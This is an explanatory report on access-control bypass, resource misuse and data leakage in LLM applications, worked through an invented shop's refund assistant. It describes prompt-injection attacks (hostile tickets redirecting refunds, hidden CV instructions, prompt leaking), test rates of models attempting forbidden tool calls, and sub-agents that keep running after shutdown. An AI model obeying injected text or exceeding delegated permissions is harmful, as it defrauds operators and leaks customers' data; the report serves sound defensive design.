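# Security risks of LLM applications: access-control bypass, unauthorised resource use and data leakage

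## What is an LLM application, and what can it reach?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that takes in text and produces a likely continuation. Companies build LLMs into customer service, search, programming tools and office software. An LLM application is software in which an LLM interprets requests or produces output that other components use. *LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025), a review of 198 papers on attacks and defences, lists user interfaces, databases and modules that process input and output among the application's other parts, and counts weaknesses in any of them among the whole system's risks.

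How much damage an LLM application can do depends largely on what it is connected to. A chatbot with no connections can do little beyond producing false or offensive text. An agent is an LLM application that chooses and carries out a series of actions through tools. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang (2026), in *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities*, observe that text that is harmless in an isolated chatbot can be dangerous in an agent with permission to write to a database.

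This report uses an invented online shop as its example throughout. The shop's website has a support assistant that reads customers' tickets, looks up orders, searches the shop's internal documents and issues refunds.

### One request from start to finish

A customer logs in and writes that the kettle in order 4471 arrived cracked and she wants a refund. The shop's web server identifies her from the login and passes her message to the assistant's software, which assembles the context window, all the text the model reads at once. The context window begins with the system instructions, in which the shop's developers describe the assistant's job and the refund rules, followed by descriptions of the available tools. Both are part of the hidden context, which the customer doesn't see.

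The software then searches the shop's returns policy, product manuals from suppliers, and old tickets for passages about damaged goods, and adds the best matches to the context window. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation (RAG).

The model then runs. It can only produce text, so it cannot open the order database itself. It writes a tool call, which is a request containing a tool's name and argument values. This call names the order-lookup tool and gives the number 4471. The surrounding software executes the call, using its own database password, and appends the result to the context window. The model runs again on the longer text and produces a second tool call, for a £35 refund, which the software sends to the payment provider using a different key. Once the confirmation comes back, the model runs a third time and writes the reply.

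| Step | Who wrote the text | Credential in use |
|---|---|---|
| Customer's message | The customer, who could be anyone with an account | The customer's login |
| System instructions, tool descriptions | The shop's developers; for a bought-in tool, its supplier | The shop's key for the model service |
| Document search | Staff, suppliers, and earlier customers through their tickets | The assistant's account on the document store |
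| Order lookup | The shop's systems, and the customer in the delivery-note field | The assistant's account on the order database |
| Refund | The payment provider | The shop's key for the payment provider |
| Reply | The model | The customer's login, in her browser |

The customer's login is used only at the first and last steps. In between, the application reaches the document store, the database and the payment provider through an account or key that belongs to the shop, whoever is chatting. By the time the model produces the refund call, its context window may contain text from developers, staff, a kettle manufacturer and several unrelated customers.

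### How the tools connect

The shop could write its own connector for every tool, but many developers use the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard for connecting models to tools and data sources. Anthropic launched it in November 2024, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind later adopted it, according to *Le protocole MCP (Model Context Protocol), norme open source*, an article on the French developer site Developpez. The article also cites the maintainers' own count of nearly half a billion monthly downloads of their main software kits.

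Under MCP, a client inside the application sends each tool call to a server, the program that offers the tool. A sample request in Google's *Scaling AI Agent Infrastructure with the MCP Stateless updates* (2026) includes the method (a tool call), the tool's name (a search tool) and the argument (the word "otters"). Since the July 2026 revision, the tool's name also appears in the message's header, where network equipment can read it without opening the body, and the server rejects a request if the header and body disagree. In the sample, the argument appears only in the body. A filter that read only such headers could identify a request for the refund tool, but not whether the refund was for £35 or £3,500.

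MCP standardises the form of a request, but its rules for checking whether the person behind the request has a right to the result are still developing. According to the project's announcement (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the July revision aligns authorisation more closely with OAuth and OpenID Connect, common standards for delegated access and login respectively. A month later, *The New MCP Roadmap*, by lead maintainers Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026), listed agent identity and security for large organisations among the priorities for further work.

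### Who may do what

Computer scientists settled the vocabulary for these questions long before language models existed. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) explains how a shared computer can limit each user to what they are authorised to do. In one example, an airline's reservation agent may make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names the agent can supply. A boarding agent may also print the passenger list for the flights they handle. The airline might withhold that list from reservation agents so that a police request for it goes to the right level of management.

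A principal is a person, program or agent to which an organisation assigns permissions. Saltzer and Schroeder describe it as the unit of accountability. Authentication establishes which principal is making a request, typically with a password. Authorisation determines whether that principal may perform a given action on a given resource. In the shop, the login authenticates the customer, but her authorisation to see order 4471 is decided separately and depends on whether the order is hers.

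Two of the paper's eight design principles apply directly to the assistant. One is least privilege, which means giving a program only the permissions its task needs. This limits the damage from an error and leaves fewer programs to investigate when someone misuses a permission. The shop's assistant needs to refund orders to the original card, perhaps up to £100, but it doesn't need to change prices or pay out to a new card.

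The other principle is complete mediation, which requires the system to check every access to every object. Saltzer and Schroeder point out that the system then needs a foolproof way to identify the source of every request, a requirement that is awkward for LLM applications. They are also sceptical of designs that save time by remembering the result of an earlier check, because permissions can change after the check.

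In the refund example, the payment provider receives a call with a valid key. Authentication succeeds because the call comes from the shop's software, and authorisation succeeds because that software is allowed to issue refunds. Both checks work as intended, but neither concerns the customer. The provider would have received the same request if the order had belonged to somebody else, or if a sentence in an old ticket had prompted the call. A program is known as a confused deputy when someone who lacks its authority induces it to use that authority. To prevent the wrong refund, the shop's own software must compare the order's owner with the logged-in customer before each call runs.

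Saltzer and Schroeder offered their principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. If part of a design violates a principle, somebody should review that part carefully. They also pointed out that security is hard to demonstrate because the aim is to prevent all unauthorised use. To prove success, designers would have to show that they had anticipated every possible threat.

### Instructions and data in a single sequence

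These checks would matter less if the model could reliably separate the developers' instructions from everything else in the context window. Conventional software routinely makes this kind of separation. For example, when a customer uses the search box on the shop's website, a program builds a command that includes the customer's words. The command is in SQL, the language most business databases use. If the program simply pastes the words into the command, a customer can type something that the database will execute. This is called SQL injection, and developers prevent it with parameterised queries, which send the command and the customer's words separately. The database engine then treats the words as a value, whatever they contain.

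David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (2025) that language models have no equivalent. Software splits the whole context window into tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the model uses the sequence so far to compute which token is likely to come next. The refund rules, the complaint about the kettle and the old ticket are all part of that one sequence.

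Developers mark the parts of a prompt with labels and delimiters, and model makers train their models to give instructions priority over anything in the data that looks like an instruction. David C accepts that such measures make an attack harder. But the labels are tokens like the rest of the prompt, and training only changes how likely the model is to act on a sentence in a ticket. Nothing between the ticket and the model's next token can block the model from acting on that sentence.

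David C gives the example of a recruiter's system that asks a model to score each CV against the requirements of a job. A candidate hides a line in the CV telling the system to approve it, and the model may then treat that line as an instruction. He concludes that developers may never be able to eliminate this problem as they can eliminate SQL injection. This is a judgement about how current models work, and he presents it as very likely rather than proven. He advises developers to plan for the worst thing an attacker could do with direct access to the application's tools. For the shop, that means planning for a stranger who has the refund key.

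### Where the idea of prompt injection came from

Prompt injection is input that makes a model depart from what the developer intended. The security company Preamble reported the behaviour privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, after finding that a user's text could override the restrictions on GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model. According to Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022), the company first called it command injection, and the researcher Simon Willison coined the present name some months later. Riley Goodside had already shown the behaviour publicly in a September 2022 tweet, reproduced in Selvi's *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks* (2022).

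Perez and Ribeiro (2022) measured how often such attacks succeed. For *Ignore Previous Prompt*, published in November, they took 35 prompts from OpenAI's page of example applications, such as one for correcting grammar, and entered hostile text in place of the user's text. They tested goal hijacking, in which the model abandons its task and prints a string the attacker has chosen, and prompt leaking, in which it prints the application's own instructions. Against the strongest GPT-3 version in the test, goal hijacking succeeded in 58.6 percent of cases, and in 70 percent when the chosen string was harmless. Small changes of wording mattered a great deal in prompt leaking, where the best phrasing succeeded in 23.6 percent of cases and the weakest in 2.9 percent.

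Goal hijacking succeeded much less often against the smallest model tested, in 13.8 percent of cases. Perez and Ribeiro concluded that more capable models were more vulnerable. A plausible reason is that a model that follows instructions poorly also follows an attacker's instructions poorly, though their results do not test that explanation. The results date from 2022 and are weak evidence of how well current models resist such attacks. The applications also had no tools, so a successful attack could only produce text.

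In these experiments the attacker was the user, which security specialists call direct prompt injection. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) examined attacks by someone who never uses the application but places hostile text in content the model reads, such as an email or a web page. The paper named this indirect prompt injection.

They described how an attacker can plant text on a page and wait for a search to retrieve it, email it to someone whose mail program uses a model, trick users into pasting it themselves, or hide it inside an image. They demonstrated attacks on code-completion tools, their own test applications and Microsoft's Bing Chat, which ran on GPT-4. In the sidebar of Microsoft's Edge browser, text on the open page could influence the model even when it was invisible to the user. They argued that feeding retrieved text to a model is comparable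 to running a stranger's program.

Direct and indirect injection differ in how the hostile text reaches the shop's assistant. A customer who types it into the chat is attempting direct injection. If the shop files her message as a ticket, and the document search later retrieves it while the assistant is helping another customer, the same text becomes an indirect injection, even though the second customer did nothing wrong.

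Writers often confuse jailbreaking with prompt injection. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang reserve the term "jailbreaking" for inducing a model to violate its safety policies, for example by producing dangerous advice. An injected instruction to refund order 4471 need not violate any such policy. It looks like an ordinary instruction to do the assistant's job, but it comes from someone who has no authority to give it.

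### Four harms and three causes

| Harm | What happens | In the support assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Access-control bypass | Someone obtains data or an action outside their permissions | A customer gets a refund on another person's order |
| Unauthorised resource use | Someone consumes computing power or paid services at the owner's expense | Visitors use the assistant for their homework, and the shop pays the model provider |
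| System vulnerabilities | Model output sets off a flaw in the surrounding software | A reply contains web code that runs in a support clerk's browser |
| Exposure of confidential data or intellectual property | Private information or proprietary material reaches outsiders | The assistant quotes a supplier's secret prices, or prints its own system instructions |

The rows of the table overlap. A customer who reads another customer's address has both bypassed an access control and exposed confidential data. Saltzer and Schroeder sorted violations differently, into unauthorised release of information, unauthorised modification, and denial of use to people entitled to it. They placed the unauthorised use of a proprietary program under release, which shows that stolen computing has long been difficult to classify. The homework in the second row can also cause denial of use, if it uses up the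 shop's monthly budget and customers with broken kettles get no answer.

The table omits prompt injection because it is a cause. The other two main causes are excess permission, where the application can do more than its task needs, and missing checks, where no component verifies that a particular request is legitimate. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang distinguish a vulnerability, a weakness in a system, from an attack, a deliberate act by a person. In those terms, excess permission and missing checks are vulnerabilities that exist before any attack, and a person who injects a prompt exploits them.

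A single hostile ticket can cause several kinds of harm. Suppose a stranger writes one that looks like a notice from the shop's management, and the document search later brings it into another customer's session. If the refund tool accepts any amount and any card, the shop can lose money. If the assistant can read every order and also send email, customers' addresses can leak. If the website displays replies without neutralising web code, the ticket can be used to attack whoever opens the page. If the assistant has none of these weaknesses, the same ticket might produce only one odd answer.

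Harm can also occur without injection. A customer might change one digit of her order number and ask where the parcel is. The model produces the order lookup, as the developers intended, and the database returns a stranger's address because nobody wrote a check that the order was hers. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, found a similar pattern in a study of familiar web flaws that attackers reach through a model. The model usually carries the attacker's influence to a component that trusts its output, rather than creating the flaw itself. Some leaks involve the model even less. Moia and colleagues cite a fault in ChatGPT's open-source software dependencies that exposed active users' names, email addresses and payment details.

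The shop can fix the cause in the order service by comparing each order's owner with the logged-in customer. A polite request for a stranger's address would then fail, and so would an injected one, however persuasive its wording. The comparison takes a line or two of code and does not depend on the model's behaviour. But it requires the customer's identity, and in the shop's original design the order service receives only the identity of the assistant's account.

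## How does an LLM application act for someone who has no permission?

The shop's order service checks only the assistant's account, which is allowed to read every order. A customer who wants to see someone else's order therefore has a reason to ask the assistant for it. Programmers had the same problem on a shared computer in the 1970s.

### Hardy's compiler

In *The Confused Deputy* (1988), Hardy tells what he calls a nearly true story about Tymshare, a company that sold time on its computers. Tymshare kept a compiler, which translates source code into a form the machine can run, in the same directory as a file of billing records. Its engineers gave the compiler permission to write files in that directory so that it could collect statistics on how customers used the programming language. Anyone who ran the compiler could also name a file to receive debugging output.

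One user entered the billing file's name as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which checked the compiler's licence, found it valid and let the output overwrite the billing records. The user could not have written to that file directly.

Hardy rejects two obvious repairs. The compiler could refuse to write to any file in its own directory, but some users might have good reason to write there. It could refuse the billing file by name, but the directory held other sensitive files, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared. The code was correct when the programmers wrote it and became wrong when somebody later granted the licence.

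He traces the fault to the compiler's two sources of authority. It needed the licence to write statistics and the user's own permissions to write debugging output, and a request to open a file didn't indicate which applied. Tymshare added a way for programs to choose between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two, and resources other than files had separate permission systems.

Hardy prefers capabilities. A capability is a reference that identifies one object and carries the permission to use it. To get debugging output, the user hands the compiler a capability for a file she can write to. A user with no access to the billing file has no capability for it, and knowing the file's name doesn't give her one.

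In the shop, the order number works like the file name. Anyone can type 4471 or 4472, and the assistant can read either order because its own account has permission.

### The condition in formal terms

Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, express the problem with a permission graph. The graph has a point for each user, agent and resource, and an arrow from one point to another wherever the first may access the second. If R is the set of arrows, an agent becomes a confused deputy when it accesses a target for a user and

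(user, target) ∉ R, but (agent, target) ∈ R.

In one example, an employee asks an agent to show all the salaries in the company. The employee has no permission to access the personnel database, but the agent does, because it does administrative work there. If the agent runs the query, the employee receives data he could not have retrieved from the database himself. A personnel manager could type the same request without any violation, so a filter that checks only the wording cannot distinguish the two cases.

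The condition involves only the user, the agent and the target, so ordinary software can evaluate it from a login and a list of permissions, without knowing why the model produced the call. Indirect prompt injection is harder to detect under the same framework, because the agent must have followed an instruction from an unauthenticated source and the resulting action must fail to serve the user's task. Detecting it requires working out which piece of text caused the action, and Siu and colleagues present the functions that would do this as ideals that real systems can only approximate.

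### The order-lookup flaw

Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian describe a simple case from a November 2025 post by Sumit Shah. A company's chatbot accepted an order number in ordinary language and passed it to a function that fetched the order. No component checked whether the person chatting had logged in or owned the order. When Shah asked for the contact details on an order, the chatbot returned another customer's email address. Further questions produced full delivery addresses, including those for several orders at once.

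The order numbers consisted of a fixed prefix and six digits, which leaves at most a million possibilities, and the company had set no limit on how many a visitor could try. The only evidence is an account by the person who found the flaw. Web developers call this kind of flaw an insecure direct object reference. On an ordinary website, the attacker exploits it by changing a number in the page's address. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian present the request as prompt injection, but it reads like any customer's question about an order, so a filter looking for hostile instructions would probably miss it.

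Their remedy is to build the ownership check into the search itself, so that the shop's lookup would find only the logged-in customer's orders. The web server has to supply the customer's identity from the login session, because if the model supplied it as an argument, a customer could ask the model to use someone else's.

*Agent-First Tool API* (2026), a design for business software, separates two decisions that many systems combine: which tools a user may use and which data those tools may return. A table of roles and tools lets a store manager search tickets but not change a brand's settings. A filter then limits each search to tickets from the manager's own store, although the search tool can reach all tickets.

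### A permitted tool and a forbidden refund

Capability gating limits which tools a model can call but does not check individual calls. A "capability" here is a tool available to the model, whereas each of Hardy's capabilities refers to a single object. Per-call authorisation checks each tool call, including its argument values, against a policy before the call runs.

Suppose the shop's refund tool takes an order number, an amount and a destination account. Hostile text in an old ticket leads the model to request a £35 refund for order 4471, payable to a stranger's account.

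| Check | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gating | May the assistant use the refund tool? | Pass |
| Format validation | Is the amount a number, and does the destination look like an account? | Pass |
| Per-call authorisation | Does the order belong to the logged-in customer, and did this account pay for it? | Fail |

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026), an audit published in June, examined whether popular agent software makes the last of these checks by default. It covered fixed versions of the public source code of LangChain, its companion LangGraph, and LlamaIndex, which are code libraries for building agents, and of the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. The audit found capability gating in all of them but compulsory per-call authorisation in none.

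LangChain and LangGraph look up the requested tool by name, usually check the form of the arguments, and then run the tool. Developers can add a step for human approval, but the libraries do not require one. LlamaIndex confirms that the named tool exists and passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit lets developers choose the available actions and restrict the API key. Within those limits, it forwards whatever amount, customer and payment reference the model supplies.

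To show the consequence, Mellafe Zuvic connected real LangChain tools to a mock merchant system and submitted a prepared call to replace the merchant's payout account with an attacker's. LangChain executed the call. The audit concerns defaults, and a careful developer can add the missing check. It excludes Stripe's remote MCP server, whose code is not public, and reports no specific software vulnerability in any of the products.

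Dantuluri and Sundi (2026), in *Delegation Without Trust*, came to a similar conclusion in August. They ran LangGraph with a scripted agent, inspected the code of two other frameworks, CrewAI and AutoGen, and found no built-in limits on what a hijacked agent could do with its tools. Both work for VotalAI, which sells access control for agents, so they have a commercial interest in the finding. LangGraph is the only framework that both they and the June audit examined, and their findings on it agree even though the two teams used different methods. Dantuluri and Sundi add that none of these frameworks is presented as an authorisation system.

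### How often models attempt the forbidden call

A missing check does the most damage when models readily attempt unauthorised calls. Mellafe Zuvic reports a companion test of 27 models that counted an attack as successful if the model attempted such a call or revealed a marker planted as evidence. The mean attempt rate was 60.3 percent for the 12 cheaper models and 18.9 percent for the 15 flagship models.

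Individual models varied widely around these averages. GPT-4o mini and GLM-4.5-Air attempted the forbidden action in every trial, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview never attempted it. Some flagship models also attempted it often. A company choosing a model for its support assistant would learn more from testing the model than from looking at its price.

The wording of the attack also matters. In separate runs, the hostile text either demanded the action crudely or presented it as a step needed to finish the user's task. Mistral Large complied with the crude version in 2.7 percent of cases and the task-related version in 45.9 percent. For GLM-4.7, the figures were 28.3 and 100 percent. Testing Mistral Large with only crude attacks would have made it look almost safe. Latam-GPT, a model built for Latin America, was an exception in Spanish, where it complied less often with the task-related version,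 though formatting problems may explain this.

All these figures count attempts in a sandbox, where the test software blocked any real effect, so they are not breach rates. The paper gives no confidence interval for the gap between cheap and flagship models. Its cheaper group consists of models that seem suited to high-volume work, but companies may run different ones. One independent researcher designed the tests, conducted the audit and built the proposed remedy, so replication by someone else would strengthen the evidence considerably.

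### ScopeGate

The remedy, ScopeGate, is a program that sits between the model and the tools. It contains no language model. For each call it works through these stages:

1. Does the policy list this tool?
2. Are the restricted arguments, such as the destination account, among the approved values?
3. If money is involved, is the amount a finite number between zero and the ceiling?
4. If the tool requires one, is there an idempotency key, a label that lets the software recognise a repeated request and avoid paying twice?
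5. Refuse everything else, including any call that causes an error.

The stranger's refund fails at stage 2. The approved values must come from the operator's own records, and the model must not be able to change them. If the model could add accounts to the list, the ticket that changed the refund's destination could also change the list.

Mellafe Zuvic tried 48 variations on forbidden calls, including altered spellings and unusual number formats, and ScopeGate allowed none. The test exposed a mistake in an earlier prototype, which had accepted the special value "not a number" as an amount because the value did not register as above the ceiling. In another test, the model GLM-5.2 played the attacker for 40 rounds and learned the reason for each refusal, but all 29 of its unauthorised attempts failed. Three payment agents built on different models each tried to pay the attacker in all ten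 trials, and ScopeGate stopped every payment.

It also accepted all ten legitimate calls in the main control test, but ten is too few to establish how often it would block honest customers. A gate that wrongly refused a quarter of legitimate calls would still have about a 6 percent chance of accepting ten in a row.

The merchant in these tests had one approved account. The shop has thousands of customers, so its software would have to read the permitted destination from the order record in each conversation. ScopeGate also does not check whether a refund is deserved, so a request from a customer who lies about a cracked kettle and asks for the money on her original card passes every stage. It checks only tool calls, so it has no effect on what the model writes in its reply.

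The shop could put such a check in several places. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) compare six places in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, a review of 89 sources, and find a recurring trade-off. A check near the model has more information about the task, but a program that calls the tool by another route avoids it. A check at the payment provider is harder to avoid, but the provider often learns only which account holds the credential. The review recommends checks at several levels.

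### Where a read-only limit disappears

Some applications divide the work among agents. One agent, the orchestrator, receives the user's request and hands parts of it to sub-agents that have their own tools. Authority then passes through several programs before the application acts.

Surapani and colleagues describe how a permission limit can be lost when one agent delegates to another. A user asks an orchestrator to summarise the invoices in an inbox, which requires only read access. One message contains hostile text requesting a payment. The orchestrator passes the payment request to a finance sub-agent but omits the read-only limit. The sub-agent then calls the payment tool with a valid credential, and the payment goes through. The payment service can authenticate the sub-agent, but it has no way to check that the user asked only for a summary.

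The limit is lost at the handover between the two agents. If only the user's request stated it, it lasted only as long as each agent repeated it. The sub-agent is unlikely to question the omission because, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), developers generally do not train models to question the authority behind an instruction. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) requires a separate decision at each boundary, since permission to read a document does not necessarily include permission to send it to anyone.

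*Bounded Agents* (2026) sets out how software can carry the limit along. A scope S has four parts: permitted resources R, permitted actions A, permitted classes of data D, and forbidden combinations of actions X. When authority passes from one principal to another, the software combines their scopes:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

The combined scope keeps only the actions that both scopes permit, along with every prohibition in either. In the invoice example, the user has delegated {read} and the finance agent can {read, pay}. The intersection is {read}, so the payment fails regardless of what the orchestrator wrote. Adding agents can narrow the combined scope but cannot add permissions to it.

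Delegation can also depend on circumstances. *Overlaying Governance* (2026) gives the example of an employee who lets an email agent read her mailbox only while the agent operates inside the company network. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) describes a sub-agent that is allowed to read one document but then tries to write to a mailbox. The software blocks the write and records the step at which the agent exceeded its authority. This example illustrates a design and is not an experimental result.

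Dantuluri and Sundi ran a simulation with 8,100 actions and 2,000 random delegations. A compromised sub-agent could reach all 8,100 actions when it inherited the full credential, but an average of only 1.5 when each handover narrowed the credential's permissions. The size of the difference depends on how small they made the tasks. The useful result is that, with narrowing, the number of reachable actions depended on the task and did not grow with the system.

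Narrowing does not deal with changes during a long task. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* warns of sub-agents that keep running after an operator has shut down their supervisor, and argues that withdrawing a permission must interrupt work in progress. *Agent-ZTA* (2026) also describes a sub-agent whose credential remains valid after a problem further up the chain, such as an attacker taking over the orchestrator. Software that checks only the sub-agent's credential would not detect the problem.

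### Delegated and short-lived credentials

The simplest credential is a static API key, a long secret string that works for whoever holds it. The shop uses one with its payment provider, so the provider cannot tell the assistant from a thief who has copied the key.

A delegated credential identifies the person the program is acting for. With one, the order service would receive the customer's identity along with the assistant's and could check whether that customer owns the order. OAuth already supports much of this, including exchanging one token for another as a request moves between services. But Surapani and colleagues point out that its usual permissions are coarse. A permission to send email, for example, does not specify the recipient, the content or the task.

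A server can issue credentials that expire quickly, which leaves a thief less time to use them. It can also bind a token to a secret key held by one program, so that a copy of the token alone is useless. Dantuluri and Sundi combined these measures with narrowing in a small test system, which accepted none of 200,000 forged tokens. As they had expected, a stolen token still worked when the attacker could also impersonate the program that owned it.

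A token with a fixed expiry time may remain valid after the task is done or expire halfway through. Issuing each token only when it is needed (just-in-time issue) fits the task more closely. The shop's assistant would hold a credential that proves its identity but gives no access to refunds. When the model requested a refund, a policy service would check the request and issue a token for that order and amount. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (2026) argues for setting permissions when somebody assigns the task. An attacker cannot misuse a credential that no server has issued, however capable the model becomes.

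Practice is well behind these designs. A survey by Zhou and colleagues, cited by Dantuluri and Sundi, found that over 40 percent of 7,973 live MCP servers offered tools without any authentication. Zhou and colleagues also tested 119 servers that used OAuth and found at least one flaw in each. The July 2026 MCP specification ties each token to one server, but it does not narrow permissions at each handover between agents. OWASP (2025), an open-source security project, lists identity and privilege abuse in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications, which draws on more than 100 contributors.

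### Permissions shared by user, agent and task

These proposals point towards allowing an action only if the user and the agent are both permitted to perform it and the task needs it. The table shows how this rule applies to the shop, including when a support clerk uses the assistant to answer tickets.

| Situation | User may | Agent may | Task needs | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A customer asks for a stranger's order | No | Yes | Yes | Blocked |
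| A customer asks where her parcel is, and hostile text requests a refund on her order | Yes | Yes | No | Blocked |
| A clerk answers a ticket, and hostile text in it has the assistant email a stranger's details to the attacker | Yes | Yes | Yes | Allowed |

The rule prevents users from borrowing the agent's authority, and would have stopped the salary query and the order-lookup flaw. Taken literally, though, it is too strict. Hardy's compiler had to write to a statistics file that no user could access, which the rule would have forbidden. The rule would also block every refund, because the shop's customers cannot send instructions to its payment provider. The shop can define a narrower permission, such as receiving a refund on one's own order under the published policy, and let the assistant use the payment key only after software has confirmed that the customer has that permission. This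 keeps the customer's authority separate from the shop's, as Hardy wanted.

The task is the hardest of the three to define, because users describe it in sentences that software has to turn into permissions. Surapani and colleagues warn that a manipulated request can produce permissions broader than the user intended. If a model sets the permissions after reading a malicious ticket, the ticket can influence the limits meant to contain it. It is safer to set the permissions before the model reads any outside text.

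Even a clear task may have no single smallest set of permissions. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) reports that this was true of 29.8 to 33.3 percent of tasks on Microsoft Graph, the interface to Microsoft's office services, and between 3 and 4 percent of tasks on Google's services. For example, either of two Google permissions is enough to read a description of a project in BigQuery, a data-analysis service. One covers 286 operations across 10 services but allows changes to BigQuery data, while the other is read-only but covers 565 operations across 27 services. Choosing between them requires someone to decide whether unwanted changes or wider exposure would be worse.

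The clerk's case is different because she may read orders and send email, and she needs both to answer tickets. The outsider who wrote the ticket misuses the clerk's genuine authority, so the formal condition for a confused deputy does not hold either. The shop could use the forbidden combinations in *Bounded Agents* to stop the assistant from reading customer records and then sending email, but then the clerk could no longer answer questions about orders. A better rule would let the assistant look up only the records of the customer who wrote the ticket and email only that customer.

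Some cases are hard to classify even with that much precision. Siu and colleagues imagine a user who asks an agent to order the ingredients for a recipe, where the recipe page contains an instruction to use a particular payment method. They call following that instruction a violation, because only the user should choose how to pay. Yet their combined formula does not count the purchase as a violation, because paying is part of the task and the formula allows an outside instruction whenever the resulting action serves the user's task.

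## How does document search reveal files to people who may not read them?

Document search is harder to protect than the shop's order lookup because the request doesn't name a file. A support clerk asks a question in ordinary words, and the software picks passages that seem relevant. The shop's documents include a returns policy that all staff may read and supplier contracts that only its buyers may read.

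### From file to passage

RAG software prepares the documents before anyone asks a question. It splits each file into passages, often a few paragraphs long. An embedding model converts each passage into an embedding, a list of numbers. Passages with similar meanings get similar lists. The software stores the passages and their embeddings in an index, often in a specialised vector database.

When the clerk asks her question, the software converts it into an embedding as well and compares it with those in the index. A common measure is cosine similarity. For a question q and a passage d,

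similarity(q, d) = (q · d) / (‖q‖ ‖d‖)

The closer the two lists are to pointing in the same direction, the closer the score is to 1. The software copies the highest-scoring passages into the context window, where the model reads them.

Nothing in the formula represents the person asking. *Securing the Agent* (2026), which studies search systems shared by several organisations, calls this the relevance-authorisation gap. On the shop's shared drive, the file system checks an access control list (ACL), which records who may open each file. The index holds a copy of the text in a separate system. Unless the software copies the ACL to each passage, the index has no record of who could open the original. The assistant's account can usually read the whole index, so it can become a confused deputy.

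Copied permissions also go out of date. If the index refreshes its permissions on Sunday nights, an employee who moves from purchasing to support on a Monday can spend the rest of the week searching contracts that she can no longer open. Budigi and Sirigiri (2026), in *Beyond Similarity Search*, attribute stale data and leaks between organisations to using a vector database as the only data layer. They propose a single PostgreSQL database for both ordinary records and embeddings, which removes the delay between separate data stores. A shop that keeps its files on a separate drive would still have to copy each permission change into that database.

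Some passages may have no permission label. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Is Not One Event*, surveyed 118 papers on RAG defences and ran their own tests. When 12.5 percent of labels were missing and the software treated unlabelled documents as open, it let through 12.5 percent of the forbidden documents. When it treated them as closed, it let through none, but ordinary answers became slightly worse. Wrong labels also let through 12.5 percent, and a rule for missing labels does not prevent this because a wrong label looks like a correct one.

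### Five passages and three places to check

Suppose the clerk asks why so many kettles from a supplier called Harwick arrive cracked. The index contains five relevant passages, but the software is set to give the model three.

| Rank | Passage | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Contract: Harwick credits the shop £9 for each cracked kettle | Buyers |
| 2 | Board memo: the shop will drop Harwick in January | Directors |
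| 3 | Returns policy for damaged goods | All staff |
| 4 | Old ticket: thin packaging caused the cracks | Support staff |
| 5 | Kettle manual: how to unpack the kettle | Everyone |

If the software checks permissions first, it searches only passages 3, 4 and 5. The model reads all three and can tell the clerk about the packaging.

If the software checks permissions after the search, it first finds passages 1, 2 and 3, then discards the contract and the memo. The model reads only the returns policy, so neither secret enters the context window, but the ticket that answers the question is also missing. If the assistant displays the number of passages it used, the clerk can also infer that two hidden passages matched. The software could search again to fill the gaps, but that takes longer.

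With D for the index and P(u) for the passages user u may read, the two methods are:

- before the search: Top₃(D ∩ P(u))
- after the search: Top₃(D) ∩ P(u)

Checking permissions after the search is convenient when a separate service holds them, because the application has to query that service about only a few passages. OpenFGA, an authorisation system that can work with any vector database, covers both approaches in its RAG guide. Namboothiri argues for checking before the search, which makes permission a condition for entering it.

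A developer could also skip both checks and instruct the model not to discuss contracts or board memos with support staff. The model would then read passages 1, 2 and 3, and the secrets would be safe only if it followed the instruction. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review of threats and defences, warns that ordinary permission rules have little control over what a model writes once it has the text. *Authorization Before Retrieval* (2026) argues that permission decisions should be made outside the model and should be deterministic, so that the same facts always give the same result.

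Liu and colleagues tested such an instruction, which forbade the model to reveal raw text from the document collection or facts found only there. They measured how many preselected facts a simulated attacker could recover in up to seven queries without having been shown them. The attacker recovered 42.5 percent of these facts from Qwen3-8B without the instruction and 43.8 percent with it. Two other models also showed no clear change, while recovery from Mistral-7B fell from 30.4 to 23.8 percent. All four models were small, and larger ones may follow the instruction more reliably, but a check before the search doesn't depend on which model the shop uses.

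### What the reported leak rates count

Liu and colleagues conclude that late permission checks are far riskier than early ones. They cite an experiment by Namboothiri in which systems that searched first and filtered afterwards exposed unauthorised context in 86.1 percent of base queries. This figure counts unauthorised passages that the search retrieves, so the late check in the kettle example fails by this measure even though the model never sees the contract or the memo.

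The survey lists separate rates of 41.3 and 29.5 percent for leaked answers, which the experiment identified by matching keywords. Checking permissions first reduced all these rates to zero. The answer rates may be too low because keyword matching can miss a leak that is worded differently. But 86.1 percent is not an estimate of how often users learned something they shouldn't have.

Budigi and Sirigiri tested row-level security as a way to separate tenants, the customer organisations that share one system. The shop would be a tenant if it rented its assistant from a company that served many shops. With row-level security, the database engine itself applies a permission condition to every search, so a programmer can't expose another tenant's records by forgetting to write the condition.

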